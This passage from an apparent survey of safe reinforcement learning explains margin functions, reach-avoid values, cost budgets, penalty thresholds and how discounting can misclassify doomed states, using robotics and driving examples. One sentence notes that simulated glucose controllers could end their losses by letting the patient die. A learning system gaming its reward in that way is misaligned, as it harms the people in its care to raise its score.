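Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, had to combine two quantities with very different sizes. Their car must swerve around an obstacle on a slippery road, and a swerve sharp enough to miss the obstacle can make the car spin. They wrote one margin for each danger. (Their signs are reversed here.)

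For collisions, the car and the obstacle are modelled as rectangles, each 5 metres by 3 in the experiments. Two rectangles are apart exactly when a gap separates them in at least one of the four directions parallel to their sides, so the margin is the largest of the four gaps. When the car is directly alongside the obstacle, with their centres 3.5 metres apart, the lengthways gap is −5 and the sideways gap is 0.5, so the margin is 0.5.

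The stability margin comes from applying a standard test to the equations for the car's sliding and turning. Its first term is the front tyre stiffness times the rear tyre stiffness times the square of the wheelbase. If each axle has a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per radian, a plausible figure for a passenger car, this term is about 84 billion for the test vehicle. Without scaling, the minimum of the margins would equal the collision margin in nearly every state until the car was about to spin.

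Jiang and colleagues divided each margin by a positive constant to make the two comparable, then merged them with a smooth minimum. Because of the smoothing, the rule that scaling doesn't move the boundary holds only approximately. If both scaled margins are 0.05 and κ is 10, the merged margin is about −0.02, so the state counts as a failure even though the car is stable and touching nothing. The scaling constants determine how many metres wide the strip of such states is.

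The researchers then learned a safety value from more than 300 avoidance runs by five professional drivers and used it as the cost for training a steering policy. In simulation, this policy and one trained on the merged margin alone both avoided every collision. But the policy trained on the safety value also returned to its lane and reached its goal in every run, while the other did so in only 70% because the merged margin has no look-ahead.

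In a test on a real car at about 15 m/s, the policy kept a larger stability margin than a conventional planner, and the car's peak turning rate was 15.5 degrees per second instead of 32.1. This was a single comparison, and none of the experiments removed the stability margin, so they don't show how much it contributed.

### Adding a target

For tasks with a goal, Hsu and colleagues combine the target margin and the failure margin in a single score. At every step they take the smaller of two numbers: the target margin now, and the lowest failure margin so far. The score of the whole run is the best of these over time:

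score = max over t of min{ target margin at t, lowest failure margin from 0 to t }.

The *reach-avoid value* of a state is the highest score that any policy can achieve from it. Here are two hypothetical runs, with the smaller number at each step in the "Step" columns:

| Second | Run A: failure | Run A: target | Run A: Step | Run B: failure | Run B: target | Run B: Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
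| 0 | 3 | −6 | −6 | 3 | −5 | −5 |
| 1 | 1 | −4 | −4 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | −2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Run A scores −1. It reaches the target at second 3 but passes through the failure set on the way. From second 2 onwards its lowest failure margin is −1, so reaching the target later cannot make the score positive. Run B scores 0.5 because it is in the target set at second 2 and has not failed by then.

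The score is positive only if both numbers are positive at the same moment, which means the system is at the target and hasn't failed up to that point. Conversely, if the system reaches the target without failing first, both numbers are positive at that moment. The maximum is at least as large as the smaller of them, so the score is positive.

Run B fails one second after reaching the target, but this failure doesn't affect its score. Hsu and colleagues point out that some states have a positive reach-avoid value even though the system can't stay out of the failure set forever. Disregarding failures after arrival is useful for preconditions, such as a rule that a car must not enter an intersection until other traffic can see it. A designer who wants the system to stay safe after arriving has to choose a target set in which that is possible.

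The value also has a recursion:

V(s) = min{ failure margin, max{ target margin, max over actions of V(next state) } }.

The inner maximum takes the larger of the current target margin and the value of continuing, and the outer minimum caps the result at the failure margin.

So, Ge and Fan (2024), in *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning*, observe that any policy whose value has the right sign solves the task, so the value need not be maximized. To save energy instead, they add two entries to the state: a flag that records whether the system has ever failed and the amount left of an energy allowance. The new target margin is the minimum of the old one, the flag (positive if there has been no failure) and the remaining allowance. The program then searches for the smallest allowance with which the system can still succeed. In simulated tasks, the method reached the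 goal about as often as existing methods, at up to 57% lower cost.

### Deadlines and order

*Signal temporal logic* is a formal language for requirements about how quantities change over time. Its *robustness score* applies the same minimums and maximums to a whole run. The score for a basic condition is its margin at one moment. "Always" takes the minimum score over a period, and "eventually" takes the maximum.

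The rule for "until" handles conditions that must be met in order. For "stay clear of obstacles until you reach the goal", the formula in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) is the reach-avoid score above, with a limit on when the goal may be reached. The two conditions need to be swapped in the version printed in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2026), which requires the robot to be at the goal until it is clear of obstacles.

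Fainekos and Pappas, who worked with a closely related logic, give the example of a signal that must rise above 10 within 2 time units whenever it drops below −10. Suppose the signal is sampled once per unit, starting at time 0, and takes the values 0, −12, 4 and 11. It drops below −10 at time 1 and has until time 3 to recover. It reaches 11 at time 3, which is 1 above the threshold, so time 1 scores 1. The other times score 10 or more because the signal is at least 10 above −10. "Always" takes the minimum over all times, so the run scores 1. If the last value were 15, the run would score 5.

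Fainekos and Pappas prove that if a run scores 1, every other run that stays closer than 1 to it at all times also meets the requirement. The score is a lower bound, so the true tolerance may be larger.

If the signal instead goes 0, −12, 4, 8, 11, it recovers one time unit late and scores −2, because the best value before the deadline was 2 short of 10. The score measures how far the values would have to move, so a signal that recovers a hundred time units late could also score −2. A designer who cares about lateness has to measure it separately.

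Some requirements refer to a level that nobody knows in advance. Chalupa and colleagues extend the scoring to rules such as "within 10 time units of a disturbance, settle within 0.5 of some constant level and stay there for 8". In one of their examples, the signal varies by 1.25 even in the 8-unit window where it varies least. The best constant level is midway between the extremes, 0.625 from each, so the score is 0.5 − 0.625 = −0.125.

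These scores are hard to use in reinforcement learning because they depend on the run's history. For example, whether a signal at 4 is under a deadline depends on whether it was recently below −10. Jagabathula and colleagues explain that storing the recent history in the state works only for small problems. They instead compute in advance a tube, a region of allowed states that moves and changes size over time. Any run that stays inside the tube meets the requirement. For a round tube, the reward at each step is the tube's radius minus the state's distance from its centre, which is a margin function once the state includes the time. This loses some flexibility, because a run can leave the tube and still meet the requirement.

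### Margins that take the surroundings as an input

When a warehouse's floor plan changes, a robot's margin has to take the current layout as an input, and so does any safety value learned from that margin.

In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) did this for cars driving at the limit of their grip. Their margin is half the width of the track minus the car's distance from the centre line. The network that estimates the safety value receives the track edges for the next 254 metres, the friction of the road and the size of the disturbances to guard against. The track layout changes the failure set, while friction, like the rain in the braking example, changes only the unsafe set. Entering too high a value for friction may make the computed safe set too large.

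On 11 simulated layouts not used in training, a filter using this network kept the car on the track throughout the tested range of friction. Its intervention rate was within 1.2 percentage points of the rates for filters trained on each layout. It also kept a full-scale vehicle within its limits in every test session. But the margin is measured from the car's centre of gravity and does not account for the car's width. If a car 1.9 metres wide is parallel to the edge, its wheels are on the line when the margin is still 0.95 metres. Subtracting half the width would correct the margin for a car in that position.

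Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, allow a different set of round obstacles at every query. The margin is the minimum, over all obstacles, of the distance to the centre minus the radius. Every obstacle, however distant, could then affect the result, so they cap the margin, counting any clearance above, say, 1 metre as 1 metre. The cap leaves the safe set unchanged because it affects only positive values. It also makes distant obstacles irrelevant. A robot that moves at up to 2 m/s and looks 5 seconds ahead can ignore everything more than 11 metres away, since it can't get within a metre of those obstacles in that time. Their network accepts six obstacles. If more are nearby, the program replaces pairs of them with a single disk that covers both, which can only lower the margin.

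A network that has to cover so many layouts will make errors. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) limits their effect. The safety value can never exceed the current margin, so the program computes the signed distance directly and the network learns only a non-negative amount to subtract from it. For the car facing the wall, that amount is v²/10. However bad the network's estimate is, the result can't be positive inside an obstacle. It can still be wrong outside one. If the network subtracts 7 instead of the correct 10 for the car at 8 metres and 10 m/s, the car counts as safe but hits the wall. The method also protects only against obstacles the robot has detected and included in the signed distance.

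## Counting violations over time

A margin function gives a number for each state, but a run passes through hundreds or thousands of states. To compare whole runs, a designer has to decide how to weigh a brief, deep violation against a long, shallow one. Researchers use four main rules for this, and a trained system can treat the same hazard quite differently depending on the rule.

### Four objectives

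In the table, mₜ is the margin at step t, cₜ the cost and rₜ the reward. E is again an average over runs, and P is a probability.

| Objective | Formula | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Worst moment | min over t of mₜ ≥ 0 | no violation, however brief |
| Expected total cost | E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ B | any violations whose average total stays within the budget B |
| Probability of any violation | P(mₜ < 0 for some t) ≤ δ | violations of any depth and length, in a fraction δ of runs |
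| Fixed penalty | maximise E[sum of (rₜ − p × cₜ)] | any violation that earns more reward than the penalty takes away |

Reachability analysis scores a trajectory by its worst moment, while constrained reinforcement learning mostly uses the expected total of violations over time, usually with a discount factor. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (*CRAX*, 2026) call this the most widely adopted formulation in the field.

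For the car in front of the wall, the expected total cost equals the probability of a crash, but the expected discounted cost does not. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) defines a discounted risk that equals the discount factor to the power n for a system that fails after n steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a system that is certain to fail at step 500 has a risk of only 0.007, so it would satisfy a limit of 0.01.

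The objectives can also rank two policies differently. Suppose that on every run, policy A takes a robot 0.5 metres into a hazard for one step, and policy B takes it 0.01 metres in for 20 steps.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in violation | 1 | 20 | A |
| Summed depth | 0.5 | 0.2 | B |
| Summed squared depth | 0.25 | 0.002 | B |
| Worst margin | −0.5 | −0.01 | B |
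| Probability of any violation | 1 | 1 | neither |

A budget of 10 steps allows A and forbids B, while a budget of 0.3 metres of summed depth allows B and forbids A. Apart from differences in reward, a fixed penalty ranks the policies the same way as the measure the designer multiplies it by. The worst-moment rule rejects both policies, although it ranks B higher.

The right measure depends on the hazard. In a smoke-filled room, the time spent inside matters most. At the top of a staircase, depth matters more, because a robot falls if it goes half a metre over the edge but not if it goes a centimetre over. Step counts also depend on the simulator's time step. Halving it doubles B's count to 40, although the robot moves exactly as before.

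### What the benchmarks charge for

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) provides a widely used set of simulated tasks for comparing methods. Robots receive a penalty, called a cost, for touching pillars, entering hazardous areas or knocking over vases. One task uses a robot hand with a forefinger joint that can turn 20 degrees either way. The cost is 1 whenever the joint is more than 10 degrees from the centre, so it is the same at 11 degrees as at 20.

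Tomilin and colleagues built a faster benchmark that runs on graphics processors and uses several shapes of cost:

- A binary cost is a fixed charge for each step in violation. A walking robot pays it when it exceeds a speed limit, and a six-legged robot pays it for each forbidden foot that touches the floor.
- A penetration cost grows with depth. For a round hazard of radius r, it is proportional to 1 − d/r, where d is the distance from the centre, so it is zero at the edge and largest in the middle. A task with hazards along a path squares this quantity for the robot's feet, which makes grazing a hazard very cheap.
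- A hinge cost is zero up to a limit and then rises in a straight line. A humanoid robot under a low ceiling pays in proportion to how far it rises above the permitted height.

Both benchmarks usually set a budget of 25 per episode. If an episode has 1,000 steps and each step above a speed limit counts as 1, the robot may speed for 2.5% of the episode on average. In Ji and colleagues' tests, a four-legged "ant" robot trained only for reward exceeded the limit on about 958 steps, 38 times the budget. A method with a budget reduced this to about 5 steps and kept 54% of the reward.

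A budget of 25 allows a different amount of violation in other tasks. The ant's simulator advances 0.05 seconds per step and the one-legged hopper's advances 0.008 seconds, so 25 steps of speeding last 1.25 seconds for the ant and 0.2 seconds for the hopper. With a penetration cost of weight 1, the budget covers 25 steps at the centre of a hazard or 250 steps a tenth of the way in. Tomilin and colleagues also tried budgets of 15 and 35 with one method, and found that lowering the budget by 10 reduced reward much more than raising it by 10 increased it.

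An engineer can rewrite the speed limit as a margin by subtracting the speed from the limit, as Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, do for five of the robots. The ant's limit is 2.62 m/s:

| Speed (m/s) | Margin | Binary cost | Hinge cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.70 | −0.08 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 5.00 | −2.38 | 1 | 2.38 |

Both costs can be calculated from the margin, but neither cost contains enough information to recover it. All three have the same boundary. They differ in how much they tell a learning program on either side of it, which the next section takes up. (Readers who consult the main text of *Safety-Gymnasium* will find the cost described as the speed itself, without the threshold.)

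Tayal and colleagues used such margins to learn safety values from recorded runs, then used those values to filter the actions of an imitation policy. The robots almost never broke the speed limits. In a separate task with a simulated vehicle, 98% of episodes had no collisions, compared with 65% and 69% for two methods that limit expected cost. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the margin, though, because the other two methods had no filter to correct their actions while the vehicle was moving.

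### How a Lagrange multiplier enforces a budget

Ordinary reinforcement learning can maximise a reward but has no mechanism for keeping a second quantity under a limit. The usual solution is to put a price on cost. The price is called a *Lagrange multiplier*, written λ, and the policy trains to maximise

E[total reward] − λ × (E[total cost] − B).

The program adjusts the price during training. After each batch of runs it measures the average cost and applies

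λ ← max{0, λ + η × (average cost − B)},

where η is a small step size. With a budget of 25, an average cost of 65 and a step size of 0.01, the price rises by 0.4. If the average later drops to 15, the price falls by 0.1. It settles only when the policy uses exactly its budget or when the price has reached zero, which means that the limit no longer restrains the policy.

A fixed penalty has no such correction. In CRAX, a method that subtracts costs from the reward stayed within the budget in 88% of the easiest tasks but only 25% of the hardest. PPO-Lagrangian, which uses a multiplier, did so in 88% and 100% respectively. However, it was often too cautious, and achieved the highest reward of any safe method in only 2 of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty. Two of the easy tasks are weak tests, because even a policy that ignored costs stayed within the budget.

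The penalty weight rises only after violations have happened, so total violations tend to swing above and below the limit during training. Ji and colleagues saw larger swings with PPO-Lagrangian than with constrained policy optimization, a method from Achiam and colleagues that restricts each update to the policy. Adjusting the weight with a PID controller, which also responds to how long the gap from the limit has lasted and how fast it is changing, reduced the swings. Final scores don't show this behaviour. Tomilin and colleagues tracked four constrained methods throughout training on the humanoid speed task. All four met the limit at the end, but three had exceeded it earlier, one of them by an average amount larger than the limit itself.

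A policy can meet its average cost budget exactly and still be badly unsafe in some episodes. Suppose a robot can walk carefully, for a reward of 1,600 and a cost of 10, or run, for a reward of 3,000 and a cost of 900. With a budget of 25, the best policy is to run in about one episode in 59 and walk in the rest. The average cost is then exactly 25, but each episode of running has a cost of 900, which is 36 times the budget.

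Setting a penalty weight isn't enough to select this mixture. Running earns 1,400 more reward than walking and incurs 890 more cost, so at a weight of about 1.57 the two score the same, as does every mixture of them. Running every time, for example, scores as well as the intended mixture. Massiani and colleagues prove this point with a smaller example, in which a system can stay where it is for no reward or collect a reward of 1 by failing. Their limit on discounted risk allows it to fail with a probability of 10%. If the penalty is below 10, the best policy always fails, and if it is above 10, the best policy never does. At exactly 10, every probability of failure is equally good. They conclude that penalties alone are poorly suited to tasks in which some risk is allowed.

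Evaluation by averages has the same weakness. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if its average cost over 128 test episodes is below 25. A robot that speeds for all 1,000 steps in three of these episodes and never in the other 125 has an average of 23.4, and passes. A designer who can't accept such episodes needs a limit on the individual run. (Limits on the average harmfulness of a language model's responses raise the same issue, which a later section discusses.)

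### When a fixed penalty is enough

Penalties work much better if the aim is to have no failures at all. Massiani and colleagues consider a system that receives its ordinary reward and incurs a penalty p once, when it reaches the failure set. They prove that above a finite threshold p*, every optimal policy avoids failure from every state in the safe set. Such a policy also earns as much reward as any safe policy can, and increasing the penalty further doesn't change this.

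The proof assumes that the reward is bounded and that the same action in the same state always has the same result. It also assumes that there is a fixed time T within which the system fails from every state in the unsafe set, whatever it does. Models with finitely many states always meet this last condition, but many smooth models in continuous time don't, because failure can be delayed for arbitrarily long. The result concerns exact optimal policies, and Massiani and colleagues leave open whether it holds for neural networks, where changing the value of an unsafe state can also change the values of safe ones.

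For a system that moves in steps, a sufficient penalty is anything above

p* = [R × (1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in)/γ − V_min] / γ^T.

Here γ is the discount factor and R is the highest reward per step in the unsafe set. R_out is the highest reward for an action that leads outside the safe set, and R_in is the lowest for one that stays inside. V_min is the lowest total reward that the best safe policy earns from any safe state. The first term is the most reward the system could collect on its way to failure. Dividing by γ^T offsets the discounting that shrinks a late penalty.

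This delay can make the threshold very large. In one of the paper's examples, a robot drives along a 1-metre shelf at 0.2 m/s and breaks if it falls off. The reward favours falling, with −1 per second on the shelf, +1 per second while falling, and 0 at the far end, where the robot can rest. If rewards lose their weight over about a second, a 1-second fall requires a penalty above 4.4, a 3-second fall requires one above 39, and a 5-second fall requires one above 295. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise penalising the earliest event from which failure follows, which for this robot is going over the edge rather than hitting the floor.

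The failure penalty needed depends just as much on the ordinary reward. The paper's second system is a satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. When the only reward was 1 for settling at the desired orbit, any positive penalty was enough. When the reward was instead 1 for being near the right distance at any speed, the necessary penalty rose to 111, because a satellite passing through that distance too fast to recover still received the reward. A third version subtracted reward for high speed and thruster use. It needed a penalty of 136, since crashing ended those subtractions. The glucose controllers that could end their losses by letting the simulated patient die had the same incentive.

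Engineers can seldom calculate p* before training, because the formula requires the longest time to failure, the rewards available in the unsafe set and the value of the best safe policy. Finding all of these would require solving most of the problem first. Choosing a very large penalty to make sure it is sufficient is harmless in theory, but in practice it can discourage exploration and make the problem numerically hard to solve. Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best, so engineers still have to find it by trial.

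### Limited time outside the normal range

Some states are acceptable for a few seconds but not for a minute. After an engine failure, a pilot may need to fly slightly too fast or too slowly to reach the runway, which wears the aircraft and leaves less room for error but doesn't break it at once. A margin that counts every such state as a failure may rule out the only safe landing, while one that ignores these states lets the aircraft stay in them indefinitely.

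Mballo, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization and Analysis of Emergency Landing Flight Envelopes with Graded Safety Specifications*, use two boundaries. Their simulated aircraft normally flies at 66 to 79 m/s. It may never go below 61 or above 84 m/s, and between the two boundaries it is in a degraded state, which uses up a budget Q. With the signs reversed to match those used here, the score of a landing attempt is

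max over t of min{ target margin at t, normal-range margin at t, remaining budget at t, lowest hard-limit margin from 0 to t }.

This score adds two conditions to the reach-avoid score. At touchdown, the aircraft must be flying at a normal speed and must not have exceeded its budget.

An earlier version of the method counted only the seconds spent in degraded states. Mballo and colleagues let the charge depend on severity as well:

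cost per second = 1 − e^(−K × x/α),

where x is the distance outside the normal range and α is the width of the degraded band, here 5 m/s. If K is 5, flying 0.5 m/s too slowly costs 0.39 per second and flying 3 m/s too slowly costs 0.95. A budget of 5 then lasts almost 13 seconds in the first case and a little over 5 in the second. As K grows, every degraded state costs nearly 1 per second, and the budget becomes a plain time limit again.

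The remaining budget is an extra entry in the state, so the method can use the same kind of recursion that computes other safety values. The limit also applies to every run, even in the worst wind the model allows, and not just to the average. But tracking the budget doesn't guarantee that a learning program will stay within it. PPOSauté, a method in CRAX, also adds the budget to the state but met the limit in only 25% of cases. Mballo and colleagues avoided this difficulty by computing the value numerically for a small model with three quantities and the budget.

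In the researchers' simulations, every state at 30 metres from which the aircraft could land safely was degraded. A rule that forbade degraded states would have ruled out every landing from that height. The researchers then adjusted the cost until the states with a safe landing made up at most 35% of the degraded region, which gave a maximum safe altitude of 33.5 metres. That percentage measures how many degraded starting points the method accepts, not how long an aircraft stays in a degraded state. The researchers suggest measures based on the worst trajectory as future work.

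### Joining worst-case safety with reward

A worst-moment objective has no term for an ordinary reward, such as the distance a robot covers. To handle energy use, So and colleagues added an allowance to the state. Many other researchers train a policy for reward and put a safety filter over it. Because the policy is trained without the filter, it may keep heading for the boundary, forcing the filter to intervene repeatedly and making the motion jerky.

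*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* combines the two objectives in one recursion. Leaving out the disturbances, which the method also handles, the joint value of taking action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) × min{r, K × margin} + γ × min{ r + expected best Q in the next state, K × safety value }.

The safety value here is the lowest margin that the policy in training will meet (apart from discounting), not the best that any policy could achieve. The program learns it alongside Q. When γ is close to 1, the second minimum dominates. An action that leads to failure has a negative safety value, so its joint value is also negative, however much reward it brings.

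The constant K is necessary because rewards and margins have different units. Suppose a robot has three possible actions, and ignore the small first term:

| Action | Reward value | Safety value | Joint value, K = 10 | Joint value, K = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 80 | −0.2 | −2 | −40 |
| Steady | 60 | 0.5 | 5 | 60 |
| Timid | 40 | 0.9 | 9 | 40 |

Both settings reject the fast action. With K at 10, the safety value caps the other two, so the robot picks the timid action, which has the larger margin. With K at 200, the cap no longer affects safe actions, and the robot picks the steady one.

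The paper proves convergence to the best safe policy, for a finite number of states and under further assumptions, if training gets close enough to a safe solution and K is at least

K* = (2 − γ) × R_max / ((1 − γ) × δ),

where R_max is the largest reward per step and δ is the smallest safety value among the safe policies. If γ is 0.99, R_max is 1 and δ is 0.1, K must be at least 1,010. If some safe policy only just avoids the boundary, δ is zero and no finite K is certain to be enough. Like the penalty threshold, K* depends on quantities that nobody knows before training. Very large values cause numerical instability, so the researchers raise K as far as they practically can.

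A neural-network version was tested on 11 simulated robot tasks in which an adversary disturbed the robot. It was trained five times for each task and run for 1,500 test episodes. The highest average cost on any task was 0.03. A conventional safety filter was nearly as safe, but its reward was much lower, at 1,170 on one hopper task compared with 3,267 for the joint method. The networks only approximate the values in the proof, so the few remaining violations don't contradict it.

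PPO-Lagrangian, trained with a budget of zero, sometimes earned more reward than the joint method. On one task with a running "half-cheetah" robot, it earned 2,214 compared with the joint method's 1,783, but its average cost was 153. The standard deviation of that cost across five training runs was 341, about as large as it can be for five non-negative numbers with that average. One run must therefore have produced almost all of the violations.

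## How the shape and scale of a margin change what is learned

Two designers can agree on which states count as failures and still write different margins. For the car facing a wall, one might use the distance in metres, and the other might use 1 for every acceptable state and −1 for every crash. An exact calculation gives the same safe set for both margins, but a learning program may not, because the results of its discounting, averaging and approximation depend on the size of the numbers as well as their signs.

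### Why an exact solution depends only on signs

Suppose the same action in the same state always has the same result, and later steps count as much as earlier ones. The score of a run is its lowest margin, so it is negative exactly when the run enters the failure set. The safety value is the best score any policy can achieve, so it is negative exactly when every policy leads to failure. (Values of exactly zero need separate treatment, for example when policies can make a failure as shallow as they like.) This argument does not depend on the size of the margins.

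With margins of 1 and −1, the car at 10 m/s has a safety value of −1 at 8 metres and 1 at 12 metres. The distance margin gave −2 and 2.

The two margins can still lead to different behaviour. Under the distance margin, the car at 8 metres, which can't avoid crashing, scores −2 if it brakes immediately and −12 if it coasts for a second first, so the program brakes. Under the other margin, both actions score −1, so the scores don't favour the less severe crash.

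The argument also fails when actions have random results, because the recursion then averages over the possible next states. Suppose an action leads to permanent failure 30% of the time and to permanent safety otherwise. With margins of 1 for safety and −1 for failure, its value is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the program counts it as safe. If failure scores −5, the value is 0.7 − 1.5 = −0.8. If safe states score 1 and failed states score −F, the value is negative when the probability of failure exceeds 1/(1 + F). A designer who will accept a risk of at most 1% needs an F of 99.

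### How discounting can hide a failure

Learning programs discount because the exact recursion can have several solutions. A car parked 5 metres from a wall has a true safety value of 5. Its next state is the same as its current one, so the recursion becomes V = min{5, V}. A value of −3 also satisfies this equation, so a program that starts from a guess of −3 will never correct it.

The discounted recursion from Fisac and colleagues, which *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* still presents as the standard form, mixes some of the current margin into every step:

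V(s) = (1 − γ) × margin(s) + γ × min{margin(s), max over actions of V(next state)}.

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the guess of −3 becomes −2.2, then −1.48, and approaches 5. The remaining error shrinks by a tenth at every step. Ganai and colleagues explain that this shrinking guarantees that a program learning from one step at a time will settle on a single answer.

The answer it settles on can have the wrong sign. Take a system whose margins are 10, 5 and then −1, where it stays for ever, and suppose it has no other course open to it. All three states have a true value of −1. With γ at 0.9, working backwards gives:

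- −1 for the failed state;
- 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.4 for the state before it;
- 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−0.4) = 0.64 for the first state.

The program therefore classifies the first state as safe, although failure is two steps away and unavoidable. Raising γ to 0.99 changes the value to −0.83, which is correctly negative. Clipping the margin to lie between −1 and 1 also works. The margins along the path become 1, 1 and −1, and the first state's value is −0.62 even with γ at 0.9.

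The 0.64 is an average score if γ is read as the probability that the run continues after each step. The run then ends at the first state 10% of the time, with a score of 10, and at the second 9% of the time, with a score of 5. In the remaining 81% of cases it scores −1. The average is positive because the large margins at the first two states outweigh the failure that is certain to follow.

When actions have predictable results, an exact solution of the discounted problem may classify a doomed state as safe, but never the reverse. This is because the discounted recursion averages the current margin with a number that is no larger, so its result can't be lower than that of the exact recursion.

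Multiplying the whole margin by 10 doesn't help, because every value also becomes ten times larger and keeps its sign. What matters is how large the positive margins are compared with the negative ones. If the margin is M at every step until failure, which comes n steps later, and −F from then on, the first state scores

V = M × (1 − γⁿ) − F × γⁿ.

The table shows how many steps before failure this value first turns positive, so that a doomed state counts as safe.

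| Margin before failure | Margin after failure | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | −1 | 7 | 69 | 139 |
| 1 | −10 | 23 | 239 | 479 |

Discounting is meant to make the recursion converge, but raising γ slows that convergence. Reducing an initial error to a hundredth of its size takes about 44 applications of the recursion when γ is 0.9 and about 458 when γ is 0.99. Programs often start with a low γ and raise it during training.

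Chen, Li and colleagues tested this approach on a simulated humanoid robot in *λ-Reachability* (2026). The robot followed a fixed policy while random events pushed it towards a fall or a collision, and a network learned to predict the lowest margin the robot would reach. With γ rising from 0.9 to 0.99, the network classified as safe between 49% and 60% of the states from which the robot later failed.

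Discounting was probably not the main cause. A version that also looked one step ahead, but with almost no discounting, did about as badly, at 47% to 60%. When a program learns one step at a time, each update moves information about a failure back only one step, and many failures lay far ahead.

Chen and colleagues instead train the network on the lowest margin over a random number of future steps, often dozens. They only sometimes add the network's own estimate of what comes after those steps, and they add it less often the further ahead they have looked. This makes the method converge without weighting the margins by γ. The error rate fell to between 0.2% and 6.5% in simulation.

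On the real robot, the rates were 20% for balance and 31% for collisions, compared with 45% and 72% for the discounted method. For balance, looking about two steps ahead worked slightly better than looking much further. The researchers suspect noisy sensors made the distant future hard to predict.

### Discounting each margin before taking the minimum

A program can keep the right sign if it discounts each margin before it takes the minimum. A margin t steps ahead then counts for γᵗ times its size, and multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign. The recursion becomes

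V(s) = min{margin(s), γ × max over actions of V(next state)}.

For the path with margins 10, 5 and −1, the values at γ = 0.9 are −0.81, −0.9 and −1. They are negative for every γ between 0 and 1, however large the early margins are.

El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) built a learning method on this idea in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*. Other researchers had already defined the discounted value and shown that it keeps the right signs, but they had not derived a recursion that a learning program could use. El-Hajj and colleagues derived one for continuous time and proved that it has exactly one solution, and that applying it repeatedly converges to that solution from any starting guess.

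The proof relies on each update bringing any two guesses closer together. If two guesses differ by at most D, their discounted versions differ by at most γD, and taking the minimum of each with the same margin can't widen that gap. The paper covers the case of reaching a target. For avoiding failure, the failure set replaces the target set and the controller maximises the value. In numerical tests, the learned boundary matched the one from conventional solvers.

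The method loses information about safe states. Over an unlimited horizon the weights shrink towards zero, so every safe state scores exactly zero, whether the car is parked 5 metres from the wall or half a metre. Doomed states many steps from failure also score close to zero. With γ at 0.9, a state 50 steps from a failure of −1 scores −0.005, which a neural network could easily estimate as zero or slightly above.

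A limited horizon restores some of the difference. Over 20 steps, a state whose margin stays at 5 scores 0.61. But the program then ignores any failure after the twentieth step.

### Steep margins and steep safety values

A safety value may have the correct sign everywhere and still be too flat in some places and too steep in others to be useful. The *Lipschitz constant* of a function is its maximum steepness, the largest change in the function per unit of change in the state.

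Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, proved a limit on the steepness of the safety value under the usual discounted recursion. Let L_m be the steepness of the margin and L_V that of the safety value. L_f measures how far the system's motion can drive two nearby states apart in one step, if both take the same action. If γL_f < 1, then

L_V ≤ L_m × max{1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f)}.

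The proof compares the values of two nearby states. If the current margin is the smaller term in the recursion, the values differ by no more than the margins do. If the next value is the smaller term, the difference is at most (1 − γ)L_m + γL_f L_V per unit of distance. Solving for L_V gives the second term in the bound.

When nearby states don't drift apart, L_f is at most 1 and the safety value is no steeper than the margin. If L_f is 1.005 and γ is 0.99, the value can be about twice as steep as the margin. If L_f is 1.02 with the same γ, then γL_f is above 1 and the theorem gives no bound.

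The theorem doesn't cover the car in front of the wall for most useful discount factors. The margin is the distance to the wall, so it has a steepness of 1 and doesn't depend on speed. But the car's undiscounted safety value, d − v²/10, drops by about 4 for each extra metre per second at 20 m/s. A small difference in speed becomes a growing difference in position. With one-second steps and the state measured in metres and metres per second, L_f is about 1.6, so the theorem applies only if γ is below about 0.62.

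Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions may not hold for the robots they study, particularly when objects make contact. The theorem also gives only an upper limit, so it shows that a gentle margin is enough to produce a gentle safety value in some systems, but not that a steep margin always produces a steep one. Their experiments are better evidence of what a steep margin does in practice.

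### Smoother margins for a safety filter

Steepness matters because some safety filters limit how fast the safety value can fall. A switching filter hands over full control at once, whereas a filter based on a *control barrier function* intervenes gradually. It lets the safety value fall by at most a set fraction per step. If the value is 1 and the limit is 10%, the next value must be at least 0.9. Among the actions that meet this limit, the filter picks the one closest to the ordinary policy's proposal.

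Such a filter needs a safety value that declines gradually as danger approaches. If the value stays close to 1 until just before the boundary, almost every action passes the test until it is too late for a small correction. Margins that a network learns from yes-or-no labels tend to have this shape, and an earlier filter for the robot arm and the bag of sweets used one.

Nakamura and colleagues' method, LatentCBF, changes how both the margin and the safety value are trained. For the margin, it draws straight lines between failed and safe examples and penalises the network when its slope along those lines departs from a small target, which requires no extra labels. For the safety value, it takes half the training data from the ordinary policy and half from the safety policy. Otherwise the network would learn mostly about cautious actions, but the filter also has to judge the actions the ordinary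 policy proposes.

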